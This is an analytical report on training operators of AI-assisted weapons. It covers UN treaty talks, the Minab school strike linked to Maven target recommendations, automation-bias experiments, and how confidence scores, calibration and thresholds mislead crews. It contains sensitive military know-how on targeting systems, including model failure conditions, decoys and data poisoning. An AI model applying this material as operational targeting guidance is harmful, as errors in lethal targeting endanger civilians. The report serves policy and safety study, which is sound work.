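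The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026), so the final training clauses may differ from those of December 2025. Russia and China are both parties to the treaty and did not block the report, but their consent is weak evidence of how either country trains its operators.

A United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations and does not require states to share source code or training data. France had pointed out a day earlier that the report was not a treaty, while Australia called it a firm basis for consensus.

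The UN text's description of an autonomous weapon could widen the group of operators whom the training clauses cover. The chair of the September talks recorded that this description depends on what the system can do, not on the purpose for which someone designed it. The US definitions depend partly on how the weapon is intended to work. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose maker intends an operator to choose them, could therefore count as autonomous under the UN text and semi-autonomous under the US directive.

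The treaty's review conference in November 2026 left the text without legal force. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on such rules. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the conference decides by consensus and that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

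### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty but puts little weight on operator training. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the whole draft as a baseline, which would include the training clauses. The paper's list of essential elements includes human control, realistic testing and predictable weapons, but not training.

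The ICRC's proposals would reduce what operators have to judge. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of a riskier target is a civilian bus that temporarily carried troops before returning to civilian use. An operator would need current information about the bus to know whether attacking it was lawful, and training on the model's errors could not provide that information. Under this restriction, operators would still have to recognise when a model had mistaken a tractor for a tank.

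Campaigners also doubt that people will reliably correct the machine's errors. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, treats automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control. If training reduces that bias only slightly, the case for limiting the weapons themselves becomes stronger.

### How the texts compare

| | Britain | Political Declaration | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
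| Who needs training | Staff who work with AI, including those who decide on its use | People who use military AI or approve its use | Operators and the responsible chain of command |
| In what | Behaviour, performance, limitations, when to trust the system, edge cases | Capabilities, limitations, avoiding automation bias | Instructions, capabilities and limitations in expected use |
| To what standard | "Sufficient competence" | Enough understanding for sound judgement | "Appropriate" training |
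| Does a change trigger retraining? | Not explicitly; users help to test updates | No; states check safety features | No; states review the legality of significant changes |
| Who checks | Officials inside the ministry | Each state for itself | Each state for itself |
| Legal or internal force | Partly compulsory within the ministry | Voluntary | None |

### General wording and verification

Such general wording is reasonable because, as with the US directive, one syllabus could not suit every weapon. The Ministry of Defence similarly declines to prescribe roles for all its organisations because they develop and use AI so differently. An international text also has to suit armies with very different equipment and budgets. Under the consensus rule, a detailed syllabus would give 128 states many more reasons to object.

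Nobody outside a government can tell whether it has kept a commitment to provide "appropriate" training. A state that gives its operators a one-hour briefing can claim to have done so as easily as one that examines them every six months. More precise wording would not fully solve the problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but to find out what a crew had learned they would have to watch exercises or question operators, and few armed forces would allow that.

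States could still disclose more without revealing their tactics. They could publish how often they re-examine operators, whether a model update triggers a new check, and which office can stop an unqualified crew from using the weapon. Other governments would have to take some of this on trust, but a country's own parliament or auditors could verify it. Negotiators have until 2028 to add this reporting duty to the UN text, though any single state could block it.

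## Teaching operators where a learned system fails, and whether it works

American, British and international policies all call for people to learn what their weapons can and cannot do, but leave instructors to decide what to teach. Instructors also need some reason to believe that a course will change how people respond to a model's output. It is fairly easy to list what a good course should contain, but the evidence that such courses work is limited, and most of it comes from civilians and officer cadets, not weapon crews.

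### What a course should cover

Teaching operators where a system fails would naturally start with the conditions in which developers trained and tested the model. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* proposes that companies selling AI to the US military deliver a "model card" with each system. The card would list the training data and its known gaps, the conditions in which testers validated the model, the conditions in which they expect it to perform worse, the failures they recorded, and the uses for which it is not certified. ARI proposes the card as part of a military purchasing reform, but an instructor could also draw most of a course outline from it.

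The instructor would still have to translate the card into conditions a crew can see. A list of image sources and sensor settings is little help to a drone pilot. The pilot would learn more from hearing that testers tried the model on tanks and trucks in summer fields, by day, from a few hundred metres up, and that nobody has tried it in snow. Crews need to hear about untested conditions as well as those where the model performs poorly, because they could otherwise mistake a lack of reported failures for reliability.

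Recordings from trials and operations are probably the best way to teach known failures. Students watch a clip with the model's label on it, decide whether to accept the label, and then learn what the object was. The clips should include objects the model missed as well as objects it labelled wrongly, since practice with one kind of error may not help with the other. They should also include plenty of correct labels, or students may learn to reject every label.

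Signs that a system is outside its tested conditions are harder to teach, because the screen may look the same as usual. The most useful signs come from outside the model, such as the first snow, a move to a new region, a different camera, or a vehicle type missing from the training data. A crew can check most of these before launch, when it has minutes instead of seconds. During the flight, a label that keeps changing or conflicts with another sensor is a reason for doubt, but a steady label does not prove that the model is right. Operators need separate lessons before they can use the confidence percentage that many displays show beside a label as a warning sign.

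Crews should see separate examples of enemy deception, including both decoys that fool people and decoys that fool models. Operators can do much less about poisoned training data, because a model trained on it works exactly as the data taught it to. They can report recurring odd errors, so that someone who sees reports from many crews can look for a pattern. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommend this kind of feedback from operators to the software.

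Crews also need to ask when the model's training images were collected and when someone last confirmed the information about a particular target. A new model can still work from a target record that is ten years out of date.

Finally, before the mission starts, operators need rules for when to stop the weapon or overrule the model. One rule might be to abandon the attack if the pilot cannot confirm the model's label by eye or with a second sensor before reaching a set distance from the target. The course should also identify where the model has a better record than people, so that operators do not overrule it there on a hunch.

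Christianson and colleagues, two of whom were serving US officers, would add lessons on the operators' own habits. People tend to take more risks with technology they think is safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them. The three writers argue that people who know about this tendency can correct it. Their evidence comes from road safety and similar fields, so these lessons are a reasonable but unproven addition to a weapons course.

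A general education in AI covers only part of this list. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Military Academy at West Point publicly describes a programme in which all cadets learn "core skills in human–machine teaming". That programme and the national security curriculum that the White House ordered in June 2026 are too general to replace lessons on a crew's own weapon.

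### What operators and commanders each need

Operators and commanders need to learn different things about the same weakness in a system, because an operator usually judges one output at a time, while a commander decides whether to use the system and under what rules.

| Subject | Operator | Commander |
|---|---|---|
| Tested conditions | Notice when the scene falls outside them | Decide whether to use the weapon in this region and season |
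| Known failures | Recognise the objects and views that the model gets wrong | Estimate how many errors to expect over a whole operation |
| Deception | Spot known decoys and report new ones | Judge whether the enemy has had time to study the system |
| Age of the data | Check that the scene matches the target's description | Find out who last verified the target, when and from what source |
| Stopping | Know the controls and the last moment to use them | Set the rules for stopping and allow enough time for checks |

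People can easily underestimate how many errors to expect. If one in a hundred entries on a target list is wrong, a crew that attacks ten targets will probably encounter no errors, but a commander who approves a thousand should expect about ten of them to be wrong.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). A Bloomberg investigation found that at least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the Trump administration. Bloomberg also reported that the Maven software had recommended the site as a target.

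A Chinese summary of the US reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), describes how the error probably happened. US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images later showed that its use had changed, and an image from 2018 shows brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

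Pentagon investigators also blamed over-reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, the company behind Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Erfan's summary adds staffing cuts to the causes, and US officials have also spoken of ignored warnings, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

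These accounts come from officials who described an internal review to reporters. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but it had not released its findings by late November. Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not show whether the person checked the recommendation or merely approved it.

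If the reports are right, the error at Minab came from an old record, not from a model mislabelling an image, so an operator who knew every mistake Maven's image recognition makes could still have approved the target. The people responsible for the target needed to know when someone had last looked at the site, which databases the software could not reach, and whether the software checked the age of its information. Some of them apparently believed that it did. The company that made the software says it was never meant to, and a course could correct this misunderstanding in five minutes.

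Training alone would probably not have been enough. The analysts' notes would have stayed in the unconnected system however well the staff understood Maven, and staff cuts leave fewer people to do the checking. The pace of the campaign, about 1,000 targets on the first day, also made checking harder. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed but the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. Commanders set that pace, so their training should cover how many targets their staff can properly check in a day.

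### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

The largest experiment on this subject suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they saw only part of each aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer.

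After most answers, participants received advice that supposedly came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They told some participants that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that testing and training were still under way.

The researchers then compared people by their AI background, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Participants with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from AI, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

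The rise from 20% to 25% is the worrying part for a training officer, because a one-hour briefing might take soldiers from wariness to misplaced trust and leave them there, though the experiment did not test this. It measured participants' existing background and gave nobody a course, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways. The fall to 16% also rests on relatively few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1.

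These percentages also combine answers changed for the worse, because the advice was wrong, with answers changed for the better, because it was right. A lower figure therefore shows less reliance on AI, but not necessarily better judgement.

People who were better at the task were also less likely to change an answer after AI advice. The chance fell by about one percentage point for each extra practice round they got right. The effect is small, but it supports teaching operators to identify vehicles and aircraft without the model, so that they can compare its label with their own judgement.

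### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets, all from a compulsory course in international relations. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

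| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, counting only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusting for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
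| Switched when the adviser, human or AI, was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public hardly responded to the description. This suggests that future officers will use a model's test record if they have it, which is encouraging for courses that teach it.

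The experiment does not show that training caused the difference, as the researchers acknowledge. They compared two existing groups and did not assign anyone to a course. West Point selects its students, and the cadets in the study were more likely to be men and to study science or engineering. They were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

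The adjusted comparison counts against AI education as the explanation. The gap between the groups remained after accounting for each person's AI background, and in the same comparison, people with more AI background were no better at resisting wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may have protected them, such as other parts of their military education or the traits of people who apply to West Point.

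The figures for rejecting correct advice also need caution. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion, and that both rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer. The calculation uses about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include many in which a person had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The true rate of aversion is probably well below 45%.

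Aversion to automation can still be deadly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the ship's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

### Practice with failures

A small laboratory experiment that did assign people to different training gives better evidence that instruction changes behaviour. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also call up the raw readings and check for themselves.

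The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and finally gave one wrong diagnosis.

When the aid missed a fault for the first time, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. By the second miss the difference had almost gone (22% against 18%), because the first group had by then experienced a miss too. A missed fault in a life-support simulation harms no one, but a weapon crew might first experience a miss when the system fails to report a real missile.

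The practice did not help with the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of all students carried out the wrong repair, and the two groups did equally badly. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by the same research team, in which students experienced wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. Those students then checked diagnoses more carefully, but did no more checking while the aid was silent.

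People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed rather than the whole machine. A drone course that shows only false labels may do nothing to change the crew's habit of assuming that nothing is there when the screen is empty. Instructors need to plant errors in every function the crew relies on: detection, classification, tracking and guidance.

Even careful checking did not always help. A fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had looked at all the readings they needed to prove the machine's diagnosis wrong. They either misread the readings or gave them less weight than the diagnosis. Practice in interpreting raw data, and in acting on it when it contradicts the model, may matter as much as reminders to check it.

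The experiment had only 24 participants, one of whom the researchers excluded, and the test came straight after the training, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts for months or holds in combat. Its main result is large, though, and a related study points in a similar direction. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that experiencing failures had particularly strong effects. This is useful for training, but one dramatic failure in a course could put operators off a system that is usually right.

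A well-known review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), is more pessimistic. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which appears when several tasks compete for people's attention. The review is compatible with the experiments, which Manzey also worked on, if "prevented" means eliminated, because exposure to failures made some errors much rarer in the laboratory but did not reduce others.

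None of these experiments taught weapon operators about their own system's failures and then measured the effect. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so research on the effect of training in such populations has barely begun. A proper trial would randomly assign crews to the new course or the usual one, then test them several months later with a realistic mix of correct outputs, false labels and missed targets. It would have to count wrongly rejected outputs as well as wrongly accepted ones, because otherwise a course that taught people to ignore the model would look like a success.

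### The objection that these are design problems

ARI argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to deception are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". By the time a weapon reaches its crew, the developer has chosen the training data and testers have decided which failures to look for. Training the crew can't make an opaque model easier to interpret or add a warning that the designers left out. ARI therefore wants companies to prove that a system is robust before they receive a contract. It also wants a law that would normally give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks.

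The argument about time is the hardest to answer. A person with two seconds to assess a target cannot use what he learned about tractors and tanks, and ARI says no amount of training can make up for this. Training also cannot make up for a lack of independent evidence. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiments, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so even a perfectly trained participant could not check the advice.

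But some errors will always remain after design, and trained people can catch some of them. When Maven performed badly on images of Ukraine, staff noticed and had it corrected. The students who had practised with missed alarms caught most of the later ones, using the same aid as the other group. ARI itself accepts that operators need training, along with clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

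A simple example shows how the two approaches combine. Suppose a model mislabels 20 of every 1,000 objects. If operators accept 18% of the wrong labels, roughly the public's rate in the aircraft experiment, they miss between three and four errors. If they accept 8%, roughly the cadets' rate, they miss fewer than two. Halving the model's errors instead would have about the same effect, and doing both would leave fewer than one.

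This calculation makes two assumptions that favor training. It assumes that a course can turn the public's rate into the cadets' rate, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that people can spot a model's real mistakes as easily as the ones researchers planted, although the smoke, distance and camouflage that cause a model's errors often mislead people too. Better design is therefore the safer investment where a developer can still make changes, and the developer should not wait for proof that training has failed before improving the design.

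Design and training also depend on the same information about how the system fails. An instructor cannot teach failures that nobody has looked for, so the testing that ARI wants before purchase would improve the course as well as the weapon. A service that buys a poorly tested model and promises to manage the risk through training will have few known failures to teach.

Fast defensive weapons are the hardest case for both sides. ARI would exempt them from its five-second rule because any delay could be fatal. Their crews can rarely correct a wrong classification in the last seconds, no matter how good their training is. Training can still improve their earlier decisions, such as when to switch on automatic fire, which sectors to exclude and what friendly aircraft to expect there.

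## What a confidence score means and how to teach it

A drone pilot who sees "tank 90%" on a screen will probably take it to mean a 90% chance that the object is a tank. That reading is justified only if testing has shown that the model's scores match how often it is right, and only in conditions similar to those of the test. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program was right about 25% of the time while its stated confidence was 90%, according to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had first received images of a single missile seen at an angle, and then images of several missiles seen from almost directly above. The figures are an Air Force general's rough summary, but the gap between confidence and accuracy would be dangerous even if they were off by a large amount.

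### Where the number comes from

An image-recognition model ends its calculation with one raw number for each class it knows, such as tank, truck and tractor. Engineers call these numbers logits. The softmax function turns them into shares that add up to 100%:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zₖ is the raw number for class k, n is the number of classes, and exp(z) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Suppose the raw numbers are 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for tractor. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives 84% for tank, 11% for truck and 4% for tractor. The model's label is "tank" and its confidence score is 84%. Some detectors instead calculate a separate score for each class, so the scores need not add up to 100%.

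The score can change again before it reaches the screen. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one object, and later steps remove the duplicates. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that in one widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, this post-processing changed object scores from too low to too high.

The software then applies a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, it discards every box with a lower score and draws the rest, so the crew never sees a vehicle that scored 0.49. An empty screen has no score of its own, because object detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied, as *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out.

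### What the number does not measure

The score concerns only the label and is not the probability that an object is a lawful target. Even when the score is 99%, a vehicle correctly labelled "tank" may be a wreck, belong to an ally or have a crew that is trying to surrender, and a correctly labelled truck may be carrying patients.

The score also does not measure how familiar the scene is. Softmax divides 100% among the classes the model knows, so a model that knows only tank, truck and tractor will split the full 100% among those three even when it is shown a haystack. If the raw number for one class happens to be far above the others, the haystack gets a high score. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested models that recognise handwritten digits on images that contained no digits. Most of the methods they tried still produced high-confidence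 answers.

Scores from different models are not comparable. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compared two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, that were equally accurate on medium-sized objects, and found that FCOS's scores matched its real performance more closely than RetinaNet's did. A pilot who has learned to trust any score above 80% on one drone cannot assume that rule holds on a drone with a different model.

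Some confidence scores are only good for ranking labels. *Fusing Multi- and Hyperspectral Satellite Data for Harmful Algal Bloom Monitoring* (2025) advises users of its algae-detection system to read the uncalibrated scores as relative, not absolute. With such a system, a label scored 0.9 is more likely to be correct than one scored 0.6, but both may be less likely to be correct than their scores suggest.

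### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, at every score, the fraction of labels that are correct equals the score. Among 100 labels with a score of 0.8, for example, about 80 should be correct.

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the labels into bands by score. In each band they take the difference between the share of correct labels and the mean score, ignoring the sign, and multiply it by the band's share of all labels. Then they add up the results:

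ECE = Σ (share of labels in the band) × |share correct − mean score|

The table works through an invented test with 1,000 labels.

| Score band | Labels | Mean score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 70–89% | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | **0.12** |

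The scores in this test differ from the true hit rate by an average of 12 percentage points. The rows are more useful to a crew than this average because they show that the gap is largest in the top band, which contains the labels a crew is most likely to act on.

A low calibration error can also mislead. If half of a model's labels in a test are right and it gives every label a score of 50%, its calibration error is zero, but the scores don't help anyone tell right labels from wrong ones. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the 80% band contains equal numbers of tank and tractor labels, and the tank labels are right 95% of the time but the tractor labels only 65%, the band is right 80% of the time overall and shows no error. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026), a study of drone detection,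 warns against trusting a low error from a test in which nearly every image contains a drone. A model that reports a drone with high confidence will usually be right in such a test, so its scores look accurate.

Testers must also decide what counts as correct. The usual rule divides the area shared by the model's box and the true outline of the object by the total area the two cover. A result below 0.5 counts as a miss. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows that this rule fails for people in infrared images from drones, who typically fill less than 0.1% of the picture. On a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high, an error of two pixels sideways and one pixel up or down reduces the result to 0.30, although the box is still visibly on the person. Among detections that the usual rule had rejected and that had no other person nearby, 84% counted as correct when Zhang and Su used a measure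 based on distance instead.

Training a model to match its scores to the usual rule therefore lowered the scores of good detections. A low score on a distant figure may mean only that the box is slightly off. An error of a few pixels makes little difference to a search, but it could matter for a munition that steers towards the centre of the box.

### Correcting the scores, and why the correction fails

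Modern models are often overconfident, partly because of how developers train them. Once a model classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, raising its scores for those answers can still improve its training result. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) documented the problem and popularised a simple remedy called temperature scaling. Developers divide every raw number by a constant T before applying softmax. They choose the T that makes the scores best match the results on labelled images kept out of training.

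With T = 2, the raw numbers in the earlier example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the score for "tank" drops from 84% to 63%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label and the model's accuracy do not change. For one network that sorted everyday pictures into 100 classes, Guo and colleagues reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

The correction depends on the images developers used to choose T. If fog halves the share of correct labels but barely changes the gaps between the raw numbers, the same T still produces nearly the same high percentages. Developers need labelled images from the new conditions to choose a better T, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in unfamiliar settings, describes recalibration without such labels as difficult. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on familiar images but worse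 as images became more distorted.

Newer models have the same weakness. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 models on satellite and aerial images, to which they added artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur. On clean images, the models were right 84% of the time on average, and most were well calibrated. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell to 34%, and at the fifth to 15%. Almost every model became overconfident. For models that were first trained on satellite and aerial images, the average calibration error at the third level was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it.

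Lehmann and colleagues also tested a safety measure that sets aside the least confident tenth of the answers for a person to check. This made the remaining answers more accurate on clean images but not on heavily distorted ones, because many wrong answers there had high scores. A rule that sends only low-scoring labels to a human analyst could therefore fail in bad weather, even if a service wrote the rule for those conditions. The experiment used artificial cloud and models that classify whole scenes, not vehicles, so the size of the effect on a weapon could be quite different.

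Object detectors vary a good deal in calibration. In a study of road scenes, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the calibration error of a detector called DETR rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, while that of the YOLO family of detectors stayed low in all conditions. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) describes a land-cover model that combines ordinary satellite images with radar and stays close to calibrated under cloud. A buyer should therefore ask for the particular model's results in bad conditions.

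Even well-calibrated confidence scores would not reveal the objects that a detector misses in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises earlier work in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores in fog, but the fog still degraded its ability to locate objects.

Averages over all conditions hide much of the variation in accuracy between them. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably changed since then, but crews still need separate figures for different conditions.

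### When targets are rare

A score can lose its meaning when targets become more or less common, even if the model works as well as before.

Suppose testers calibrate a model on 1,000 targets and 1,000 other objects. The model gives a score of about 0.9 to 90 of the targets and 10 of the other objects, so 90% of the objects with that score are targets. A unit then uses the model in an area where only 1% of objects are targets, so 10,000 objects include 100 targets and 9,900 other objects. As in the test, the model gives a score of about 0.9 to 9% of the targets and 1% of the other objects, which makes 9 targets and 99 other objects. Only 9 of the 108 objects with that score, or about 8%, are targets.

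The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. If half the objects are targets, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If one in a hundred is a target, the odds before anyone looks at the score are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 × (1/99) ≈ 0.09, again a probability of about 8%.

| Share of objects that are targets | Chance that an object with a score of 0.9 is a target |
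|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

In the area where one object in a hundred is a target, the model's score would have to be about 0.999 for the real probability that an object is a target to be 90%. Distribution shift would usually make this worse, since the example assumes that the model recognises everything as well as it did in the test.

Nobody in a war knows exactly what share of the vehicles in an area are targets, but a rough estimate is enough to avoid the worst mistakes. The same score means something very different for a column of vehicles moving towards the front at night than for cars parked in a town. So intelligence about the area can matter more than whether the screen shows 80% or 95%. Operators may need this lesson most late in a campaign, when the enemy has lost or hidden most of its vehicles and civilian ones make up more of what the drones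 film.

### Missed targets and false alarms

Lowering the threshold makes the software flag more real targets and more false ones. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used both settings in an experiment on finding naval mines in sonar images. The software was right in 83 of every 100 images at both settings, but it made different kinds of mistakes. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

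| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines missed, out of 50 | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms, out of 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Share of alarms that are real mines | 87% | 79% |
| The same share if only one image in 100 contains a mine | 6% | 4% |

The better setting depends on the purpose. A navy that wants to sail through a channel will accept many false alarms, because a missed mine can sink a ship and a false alarm only delays it. When a weapon is about to attack, a false alarm may kill civilians. Software that a service set up for surveillance may therefore have the wrong threshold for a strike, and nothing on the screen would show that the purpose had changed. The choice of threshold belongs to commanders because it is a decision about which mistakes to risk, and operators need to know what their commanders chose.

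A threshold's error rate is also not guaranteed to hold in new conditions. Developers usually set the threshold using familiar images, and one that misses one target in ten on those images may miss half in fog.

In the mine experiment, 70 people recruited through a university searched the images with and without the software. The researchers told half of them how many false alarms to expect. These participants trusted the software more and were about equally ready to report a mine under both settings, while the others reported mines more readily when the software did. But knowing the false-alarm rate did not make people better at telling mines from rocks. With practice, participants were right 84% of the time on their own and 81% or 82% with the software. Information about error rates seems to steady people's judgement, but they still need skill at reading the image.

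### How people use the number

People respond to confidence scores. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants relied on AI predictions more when they saw a score above 80% and less when they saw one below 60%. Without scores, they relied on the AI about equally in all cases. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast-cancer diagnosis, found that low scores reduced users' trust and agreement and made them take longer. That delay would be welcome in a planning cell, but operators in an air-defence post may not have time for it.

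It is less clear whether the scores lead to better decisions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites earlier research that found no evidence that they improved accuracy, while *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites other work in which percentages did improve performance. The findings may differ because a score helps only if it adds something to what the person can already see.

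A confidence score that doesn't match the system's accuracy does harm, and few people notice the mismatch. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers varied only the average confidence displayed. In a second experiment with another 126 people, they told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice answers.

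| Average displayed confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI | Noticed the mismatch without help | Noticed with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% | 76% |
| 70% (right) | 57% | 11.9 points | – | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% | 74% |

People benefited nearly twice as much from the AI when its scores were accurate as when they were ten points too low. The help made most people aware of the mismatch between scores and accuracy, but they then distrusted the AI's answers generally and rejected good advice, so their results did not improve significantly. A course that tells crews only that a model is overconfident might have the same effect.

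People understandably missed a gap of ten points, since even a statistician could not reliably tell 70% from 80% after a few dozen examples. Larger gaps are easier to find. If labels scored at 90% were right 90% of the time, three or more out of four would be wrong less than once in 250 tries. A crew could therefore point the drone at four known vehicles before a mission and have good reason to stop trusting the scores if three labels were wrong. The vehicles have to be different, because four pictures of the same truck test little more than one picture would.

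More practice with feedback gave better results in a newer experiment. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a cloud of moving dots, an AI's answer about which colour was more common, and the AI's confidence score. Participants decided whether the AI was right, then learned whether it was. The two colours were equally common, so only the confidence score could help them decide. The session had 50 rounds and took about nine minutes. Among people with an overconfident AI, the share of correct decisions rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, it rose from 62% to 88%.

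When the researchers reversed the scale, so that low scores meant the AI was more likely to be right, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. People can apparently learn to adjust for scores that are too high or too low, but many do not learn that a higher score means the AI is more likely to be wrong. If an enemy's decoys get higher scores than real tanks, a crew may need an explicit warning.

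These results are encouraging, but the task was unusually easy. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect player could have reached 97%, and participants had nothing else to watch. They also learned the correct answer within seconds, while a drone crew may never find out what it hit. Still, the contrast with the city photographs suggests that instructors should let people learn through practice how much to trust each score, instead of giving them a general verdict on the model.

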